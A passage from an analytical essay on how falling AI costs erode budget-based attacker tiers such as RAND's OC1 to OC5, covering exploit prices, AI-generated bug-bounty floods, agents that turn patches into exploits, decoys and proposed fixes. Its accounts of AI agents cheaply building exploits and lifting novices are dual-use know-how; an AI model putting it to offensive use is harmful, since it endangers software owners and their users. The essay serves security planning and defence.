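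One seller advertised an exploit for an already public Windows flaw at $10,000 and an exploit for an undisclosed Windows flaw at $150,000. The two flaws may differ in other ways, but the gap suggests how much of an exploit's price is for secrecy. What remains after disclosure, R, belongs in the value of an exploit too:

V = v × L + R.

If R were $50,000, it would make up 6% of the value of the seven-year exploit and 29% of the value of the one-year exploit. Some states collect R by reusing exploits after others have noticed them. According to Ellis, elite Chinese teams pass exploits down to less skilled ones. In 2021 one Chinese group was exploiting a flaw in Microsoft's Exchange email server two days before anyone reported it to Microsoft, and several others began exploiting it within 24 hours of the patch.

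TrendAI's averages are less reliable than that single advertisement. Its study gives a price range of $500 to $115,000, but its table lists exploits for VMware's ESXi server software at more than $1 million. The table also lists old flaws in Microsoft Office at $100,000, the same as the company's own bounty programme pays for new ones. Old flaws may be priced that high partly because a criminal buyer gets a working exploit, while the bounty programme may get only a report. But the study's figures are also asking prices, which buyers may have refused.

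AI could lower R as well. A patch shows which lines of code the maker changed, and Mythos Preview turned eight of 18 Firefox patches into working exploits. An attacker who can do this for a few thousand dollars won't pay $10,000 for an exploit on a forum. TrendAI's data end before these tools spread, so they are a useful baseline for measuring a fall but do not show one.

Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) that AI is measurably changing the pace at which people find and exploit flaws. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the number of flaws disclosed each month rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Google saw attackers exploit 141 flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

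| Flaws exploited per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| All others | 2.6 | 6.6 |
| Total | 10.6 | 17.6 |

Only the zero-day figures are Google's own monthly averages; the others are calculated from its totals. Exploitation of already public flaws more than doubled, accounting for four of the seven extra flaws a month. Google's researchers think attackers may find it easier to have AI analyse patches and disclosures than to search for new zero-days. In one case, an AI agent working for defenders found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Google's researchers saw one group exploit it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups within a week.

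Zero-day attacks rose by less than 40% while the published AI cost of finding some flaws fell tenfold or more. This is weaker evidence against cheap zero-days than it seems, because Google can count only the attacks that somebody notices, and its data stop in August, the month in which XBOW built its Chrome chain. Eleven attacks a month would come to 132 a year, above the record of 100 in 2023 that *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reported.

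As a rough estimate, if the chance that outsiders find a given flaw had doubled along with disclosures, the average exploit's life would have fallen from seven years to about five, a much less dramatic change than the half-day. But Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*, reported that a handful of companies, including the router firm Totolink and Oracle, account for many of the new disclosures. Disclosing a flaw in a router that no intelligence service wants to attack doesn't shorten the life of an iPhone exploit. Only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026 has turned up in an attack.

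### Bounty programmes under a flood of reports

On 1 October 2026 Google stopped accepting reports of code flaws in its open-source products, such as the programming language Go, through the bounty programme it launched for them in 2022. It blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Google still accepts some of these reports through its cloud bounty programme and has promised an update in early 2027. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had ended their cash rewards in January 2026 for much the same reason.

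AI makes a worthless report almost free to write. If a report costs $1 to produce and the reward is $5,000, sending such reports is profitable as long as more than one in 5,000 earns the reward. The recipient has to check each one, which can take an engineer hours.

A flood of this kind lowers q, the chance that someone who finds a real flaw gets the reward. Suppose a programme's reviewers can read 100 reports a month. If 100 arrive, everyone with a real flaw gets an answer. If 1,000 arrive and the reviewers read a random tenth, q falls to 10%, and an unclaimed $5,000 reward shows only that a flaw probably costs more than $500 to find.

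When the company closes the programme, R falls to zero, and so does the lower limit that a planner can draw from it. The freeze doesn't show whether flaws in Go have become cheap or expensive to find. Under Ozment's scheme, in which the reward rises until somebody claims it, a sudden supply of cheap genuine flaws would have led to a series of claims at low prices. Google closed its programme when that information would have been most useful to planners, though it had good reason to protect its reviewers. A refundable deposit on each report might have kept the price signal, at the risk of putting off newcomers.

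People also report flaws without being paid. AISLE announced in September that it had found six more flaws in curl, after OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had found none, and that the maintainers had fixed all six. AISLE and the AI laboratories gain publicity from such reports. A software maker can therefore learn of serious flaws regularly for free, although each may have cost thousands of dollars to find.

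Rewards for the hardest targets, such as Apple's $2 million and the $250,000 that Google paid XBOW, have held up better. These programmes require proof, such as a working exploit or a captured flag, so worthless reports don't qualify. XBOW's claim also shows that at least one team could build the chain at a profit. If AI costs keep falling and Google keeps the reward at $250,000, more teams should claim it. If Google then cut the reward, that would be one of the first public signs that the price of a complete exploit chain had fallen.

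## Does a budget-based definition keep its meaning as costs change?

Cheaper AI immediately helps attackers who build their own exploits, even if brokers and bounty programmes never change their prices. RAND set its budget ceilings in 2024, and $1,000 or $1 million now buys more. A company that still uses those sums to describe its attackers is describing stronger attackers than it was two years ago, perhaps without realising it.

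### How quickly a fixed budget drifts

Suppose the cost of an attack falls by a factor of g every year. After t years, a budget of B dollars buys as much as

B × gᵗ

dollars bought at the start. If costs halve every year, $1 million buys after three years what $8 million used to buy. A planner who wanted the definition to keep its old meaning would have to cut the ceiling to B/gᵗ, which is $125,000 in this example.

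RAND's budget ceilings rise by a factor of 10 or 100 from one level to the next, so the formula also gives the time until one level can afford what the next level could originally afford.

| Yearly fall in attack costs | Time to cross a 10-fold gap (OC1 to OC2, OC3 to OC4) | Time to cross a 100-fold gap (OC2 to OC3, OC4 to OC5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold (Moore's law) | 5 years | 10 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
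| 10-fold | 1 year | 2 years |
| 100-fold | 6 months | 1 year |

Cryptographers allowed for the rate in the top row when they added 14 bits to key lengths to offset twenty years of falling hardware costs. At that rate, RAND could revise its figures only every few years without much harm.

A tenfold fall in costs would affect the levels unevenly. OC1's $1,000 would buy what OC2's budget used to buy, and OC3's $1 million would buy what OC4's used to. But OC2's $10,000 would buy only what $100,000 used to, which is a tenth of OC3's budget.

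RAND recommended measures that experts in 2024 expected to stop most OC2 attackers. If attack costs fall tenfold, a company that keeps those measures faces OC2 attackers who can do with $10,000 what used to cost $100,000. Its claim to withstand OC2 may become false even though neither its defences nor the wording of the claim has changed.

### A WordPress exploit at $500,000 and at $25

Searchlight Cyber compared the $25 it spent searching for a WordPress exploit with the $500,000 that brokers advertise for one. The table uses both figures as stated.

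| Level | Budget ceiling | Exploits it buys at $500,000 | Searches it buys at $25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | $1,000 | 0 | 40 |
| OC2 | $10,000 | 0 | 400 |
| OC3 | $1 million | 2 | 40,000 |
| OC4 | $10 million | 20 | 400,000 |

At the broker's price, only attackers at OC3 and above can afford the exploit. At $25 a search, an amateur can afford 40 searches. If one search in 20 succeeds, 40 searches give an 87% chance of finding at least one exploit, but if one in 200 succeeds, the chance is 18%.

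The amateur also has a time limit, which now restricts this attacker more than money does. RAND gives OC1 several days, and Searchlight Cyber's search used half of the weekly allowance on a $200 monthly plan. The $1,000 would pay for five plans, which allow only ten searches in the first week. If one search in 20 succeeds, that lowers the chance of at least one success from 87% to 40%.

OC1 also describes a person with limited expertise, unlike Searchlight Cyber's researcher. OC2, which describes a capable specialist with several weeks, is a closer match. A specialist who ran all 400 searches would have a 98% chance of success even if only one search in 100 worked on average. The exploit has therefore probably moved from OC3 to OC2, and possibly to OC1.

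Whether it has reached OC1 depends on how far AI can replace skill. In an earlier RAND study, people with and without technical backgrounds had eight hours and the chatbots of August 2025 to solve hacking challenges, and almost nobody solved the harder ones. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with prompts that contained no real security knowledge. Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, and all of them together for less than $20. These challenges are much easier than hacking WordPress, but the people in the first study could not have solved the harder ones by spending another $1,000 on chatbots.

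### What AI has not made cheaper

The formula works only if g is the rate for the whole attack, and AI lowers the cost of some parts much more than others. If attack costs fell tenfold every year from 2024 to 2028, $100,000 would buy in 2028 what OC5's $1 billion bought in 2024. But nobody could hire 1,000 experts for $100,000, or buy access that a state had spent decades building.

Let s be the share of the attack's cost that AI affects, and suppose that this part becomes G times cheaper. The attack then costs

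1 − s + s/G

of what it did before. In the earlier example of the customer database, the exploit cost $150,000 and the search inside the company's network cost $50,000, so s was 75%. A tenfold fall in the price of the exploit reduces the total from $200,000 to $65,000, and the attacker's budget goes about three times as far. Even a free exploit would make it go only four times as far.

Some steps of an attack are already so cheap that further price drops hardly matter. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) measured the cost of having AI models write deceptive emails, each tailored to one person's social media posts. Each email cost less than one cent, even with the most expensive model. If models became a hundred times cheaper, an attacker would save less than $10 per thousand emails and would still have to deliver them and use any stolen passwords before somebody noticed.

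Attacks that rely on people have not become cheaper in the same way. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that experts at the workshop behind the paper consistently ranked human intelligence, or gathering secrets from people, as the most serious kind of threat. Some of these attacks were always cheap, since an employee may reveal a secret at a conference for nothing. Others require someone to win a researcher's trust or persuade them to risk prison, and a cheaper AI model doesn't reduce that risk.

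Access and infrastructure are also hard to buy. The same experts thought that attackers at OC1 and OC2 would struggle to tamper with a target's hardware before delivery, because this takes physical access, relationships with manufacturers or a long-term presence. Zhang lists infrastructure separately from money because an attacker already controls its infrastructure and can use money to acquire more. A state that can intercept a country's phone calls has an advantage that a criminal with the same budget can't simply buy.

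Secrecy may even have become more expensive, because an exploit that AI helps other people rediscover has to be replaced sooner.

### Why one rate of decline is not enough

If costs kept falling tenfold every two months, as Xint found for one Chrome flaw, they would fall a millionfold in a year, which is not a reasonable forecast. Xint's result also isn't enough to calculate a rate, because its May attempt on the flaw failed at the price it tried, so the cost for that month is unknown.

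Costs can also rise as models improve. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) tested three versions of Claude Opus on a deliberately vulnerable practice network. Opus 4.6 found 27 weaknesses for $72.30, Opus 4.7 found 29 for $89.70 and Opus 4.8 found 31 for $112.40. The average cost per weakness rose from $2.68 to $3.63. Opus 4.8 found four more weaknesses than Opus 4.6 for an extra $40, or about $10 each. An attacker who needs only one weakness has no reason to pay for the newer model.

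The software around the model made a bigger difference. Without the study's harness, the program that organises a model's work and tools, Opus 4.8 found only 18 weaknesses for $148.60, or $8.26 each.

AI probably reduces costs most for targets that attackers used to ignore. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that a shortage of skilled people used to protect unusual and little-used systems, because breaking into them took too much work for the reward. Suppose a small hotel's booking system is worth $2,000 to a thief, and a specialist who charges $100 an hour would need 40 hours to break in. The attack would cost $4,000, so the thief leaves the hotel alone. If an AI agent can try for $50 and succeeds one time in ten, a success costs $500 on average and the attack is worthwhile.

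Costs may change differently for the hardest targets. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) warns against assuming that the price of a finished exploit chain will fall to the cost of running a model, because a flaw, a demonstration and a reliable chain are different products.

Even a uniform fall in the price of AI wouldn't improve every attacker's chances in proportion. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the number of tokens an agent could use raised its success rate by about the same number of percentage points. If each doubling adds five points, making tokens ten times cheaper adds about 17 points for an attacker with the same budget. By contrast, an attacker who could search ten times as many keys would be ten times as likely to find the right one.

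### What happens when defenders search too

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws, which changes what an attacker's budget buys. In a hypothetical example, a program contains ten flaws that are equally hard to find. The defender spends $1,000 on searching and fixes every flaw it finds, and then an attacker spends $1,000 with an equally good model. A search that costs c has a 63% chance of finding any particular flaw, and spending more works like repeating the search independently.

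| Cost c | Attacker's chance of finding a flaw if the defender does not search | Attacker's chance if the defender searches first |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 63% | 59% |
| $1,000 | More than 99% | 93% |
| $250 | More than 99% | 17% |

Falling costs can first make an attack easier and then make it very difficult. When AI cuts c from $10,000 to $1,000, the attacker gains, because the defender misses more than a third of the flaws and the attacker needs only one. When c falls to $250, the defender finds nearly all of them, and a bigger budget would hardly help the attacker because there is only a 17% chance that any flaw remains.

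This fits the forecast in the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), which expects AI to favour attackers in the near term and sees potential for defenders in the long term. The example is optimistic about defence, though, because it leaves out new flaws that programmers add later and assumes that both sides' tools notice the same flaws. It also assumes that the defender fixes everything, whereas software makers were far from fixing all the flaws that Carlini and colleagues reported. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the US think tank CSIS, argues that AI won't strengthen defences automatically and that governments and companies have to get the tools into defenders' hands.

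Defenders can also waste an attacker's time. A honeypot is a decoy system that looks real and contains nothing of value. *Make the Adversary Spend More* proposes decoys that remember each intruder, so that someone who returns a week later finds the files they left behind and keeps working. It gives the attacker's expected gain as

U = p × q × V − C

where p is the attacker's estimate of the chance of reaching the target, q is how far the attacker trusts that whatever they find there is real and useful, V is its value to the attacker and C is the cost of the operation.

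Suppose a thief expects p = 10%, q = 80%, V = $100,000 and C = $5,000, which gives an expected profit of $3,000. If rumours of decoys reduce p to 5% and q to 50%, the thief expects to lose $2,500 and stays away. If AI then cuts C to $500, the thief expects to gain $2,000 and comes back. As attacks get cheaper, decoys have to take up more of the attacker's time, or cause more doubt, to keep deterring attackers.

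A state that values the same data at $50 million would expect to gain about $1.2 million even with the decoys in place. *Make the Adversary Spend More* acknowledges that decoys cannot make an attack cost more than it is worth to an attacker who places an almost unlimited value on the target. Against such an attacker, decoys can only cause delay and reveal how the attacker works.

Some defences set a limit that an attacker can't raise by spending more. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) recommend a physical limit on how fast data can leave the area that holds a model's weights. At one megabyte a second, copying two terabytes of weights would take 23 days. An attacker with $1 billion would have to wait as long as one with $1,000, or find another way to get the weights out.

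### Which published tiers have changed

The standard by Thiergart and colleagues comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that aims to make protection against OC5 possible for AI companies by 2028 or 2029. The March 2026 draft keeps RAND's description of OC5. The group invites corrections and expects "significant refinement". The draft's three most prominent open questions concern staff vetting, malicious data from outside and the security of long-distance network links.

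Keeping the OC5 figure does little harm because much of an OC5 attacker's strength comes from people, infrastructure and long-established access, and an operation with $1 billion can already afford any exploit on the market. Cheaper exploits matter much more for the OC1 and OC2 ceilings, which RAND also left unchanged. RAND's July 2026 report calls its framework a starting point rather than a permanent standard. The expert workshop behind it took place in May 2025, before the AI results that cut costs most. A month before the report appeared, RAND published evidence from Sperisen and colleagues that novices could now do much more.

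The people behind RAND's levels expected the change. Some of them warned in a 2025 proposal, published by the think tank IFP, that AI models would increasingly empower "less-resourced adversaries".

Zhang's taxonomy has new tiers, with boundaries at $1,000, $50,000, $1 million and $10 million. Three of the four match RAND's ceilings, and the $50,000 boundary is five times OC2's ceiling. Zhang set the boundaries by looking for clusters in attackers' actual spending, mostly on terrorist plots. The September 11 attacks cost roughly $900,000 in 2026 dollars, which puts them in the tier that ends at $1 million. Such tiers can stay accurate about how much attackers spend even as they become badly outdated about what the money buys.

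*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), a template for arguing that an AI system can't help attackers much, shows why the date of a tier matters. It treats a budget of $1,000 and several weeks as equivalent to OC1, although RAND allows only several days. It defines "uplift" as help that raises an attacker to the equivalent of a higher tier. Suppose a new model lets an amateur do what a professional could do in 2024. Measured against the 2024 tiers, the model provides uplift. It would provide none if other models had already done the same for amateurs and the evaluator had updated the tiers. Two evaluators who agree on what the model can do could therefore disagree on whether it provides uplift, because they use tiers from different dates.

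### Six ways to repair the definition

The table shows how each repair would change a company's claim to be "secure against a $1 million attacker".

| Repair | How the claim might read |
|---|---|
| Date the budget | Secure against $1 million at July 2026 attack costs |
| Use a price index | Secure against $1 million, adjusted every six months for the cost of a standard set of attacks |
| Change the unit | Secure against an attacker who uses ten billion tokens |
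| Compare spending | The company spends four times as much on finding its flaws as an attacker would |
| Test again on a schedule | Testers with $1 million failed in July 2026 and will try again in January |
| List capabilities | Secure against an attacker who can find unknown flaws in well-defended software |

The easiest fix is to attach a date to each budget. Zhang states every tier in 2026 dollars and checked the tiers against current prices, such as the cost of a Claude subscription on 21 April 2026. The date should be that of the evidence, which would be 2025 for RAND's latest report. The main objection is that readers can see from the date that a figure is old, but not what the current figure is. Zhang adjusts figures for past attacks for inflation, but adjusting a budget ceiling this way would make the drift worse. At 3% inflation, a $1,000 ceiling would rise to $1,030 after a year,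 but if attack costs had halved, it should be $500.

A price index would give the replacement figure. Statisticians measure inflation by pricing the same basket of goods every month, and testers could do the same with a fixed set of attacks. The closest data come from *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026), which ran AI systems on 869 flaws and counted the working exploits each system produced per $1,000.

| System | Exploits per $1,000 | Cost per exploit |
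|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.19 | $239 |
| DoGNAVY-Exploit with GLM-5.3 | 8.64 | $116 |
| DoGNAVY-Exploit with GLM-5.2 | 18.94 | $53 |

GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 are open-weight models, which anyone can download. An index that followed the cheapest system would fall 78% from GPT-5.5's cost, while one that followed the later GLM model would fall by only about half.

Choosing the weights for the basket is a more serious problem. Suppose the basket contains one WordPress exploit, which falls from $500,000 to $25, and one bribe, which stays at $80,000. The total cost falls about sevenfold. But if the index multiplies the two price ratios and takes the square root, as some price indices do, it shows a 141-fold fall. Statisticians weight bread and rent by what households spend on them, but nobody knows what attackers spend on exploits and bribes. The basket also goes out of date, because software makers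 fix the flaws in it and new models' training data may include them.

Budgets could be set in tokens, computing power or time instead of dollars. AISI already limits its agents by tokens, so a fall in the price of a token doesn't affect its tests. But token prices differ between models. In one set of AISI's tests, with a limit of 50 million tokens, every run cost less than $60. The same number of tokens from Claude Mythos Preview would have cost about $6,250, by the figures in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026). A better model can also solve the same problem with fewer tokens, so a fixed token limit allows more as models improve. Time works better where the defender controls the speed, as with the limit on copying weights.

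*Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* proposes comparing what the two sides spend. It argues that a defender has to spend more tokens finding flaws than attackers will spend exploiting them, much as the users of a cryptocurrency have to outspend anyone trying to falsify its records. The main attraction of using the ratio of the two sides' spending is that falling prices cancel out. But the ratio doesn't determine the risk. In the earlier example, both sides spent $1,000, and the attacker's chance of success was 59%, 93% or 17% depending on c. With c at $1,000, the defender would have to spend about four times as much as the attacker to reduce that chance to 10%.

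Defenders can't observe what attackers spend. *Make the Adversary Spend More* defines a "deception exchange rate" as the attacker effort that a decoy uses up, divided by the defender's costs. Its experiments measured only the defender's costs, and showed that a better design cut the cost of running a decoy by about 63% per intruder session. Attacker effort has to be inferred from signs such as how long an intruder stays. The ratio is therefore useful for choosing between decoys, but much less useful for stating how strong an attacker a company can resist.

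Repeated testing measures attack capability directly. Sperisen and colleagues gave new agents the challenges that had defeated people with chatbots, and government testers also test important new models when they appear. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the UK AISI and CAISI, a US government centre, covers a Chinese model whose developer planned to release its weights within 11 days of its launch. The testers found Kimi K3 well behind the strongest models, which suggests that attackers who rely on downloadable models still had to pay more for some attacks or could not carry them out at all.

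However, testers can't spend as much as the strongest attackers. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* calculates that AISI's ten attempts to take over a simulated company network with Mythos Preview cost $125,000. A test at OC3's ceiling would cost up to eight times as much, which a large company could afford. Nobody is going to spend $1 billion a year to check what OC5 can do. AISI also acknowledges that its simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. Sperisen and colleagues want tests to include active defenders, but such tests cost more and the results depend on how good the defenders are.

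AI companies mostly use lists of capabilities to define when a model's hacking ability would call for stronger safeguards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the policies of three companies, none of which uses an attacker's budget. OpenAI's "High" threshold covers a model that can automate complete attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of important flaws. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on whether the model would add harm "at severe scale". Anthropic had no such threshold, because its February 2026 policy dropped a category that the previous version had left undecided.

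Without prices, though, a capability list doesn't distinguish an exploit that costs $25 from one that costs $25 million. Differences in wording can also change how a model is classified. Anterola and colleagues note that a model could meet OpenAI's "High" threshold without meeting Google DeepMind's, because OpenAI's depends on what the model can do and Google DeepMind's depends on the harm that would follow. They propose estimating the harm in dollars by multiplying the number of attacks, the chance of success and the damage from each, though they describe their inputs as illustrative.

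Anthropic scores people who misuse its models on signs such as clear intent, technical skill and attempts to avoid detection, so the score doesn't depend on prices. Its model Claude judges their skill from their prompts and tools, but skill is becoming a less reliable guide to what somebody can do. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) gives the example of criminals with no knowledge of cryptography who sell ransomware, programs used to encrypt a victim's files and demand payment.

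The objections to testing and to capability lists apply at different levels. Testers can check several times a year what an attacker can buy for $1,000 or $10,000, the levels where costs are changing fastest. For OC4 and OC5, where full-scale tests are impractical, a planner can list what the attacker already has, such as insiders, intercepted communications and a stock of secret exploits, and treat the budget as a minor part of the description.
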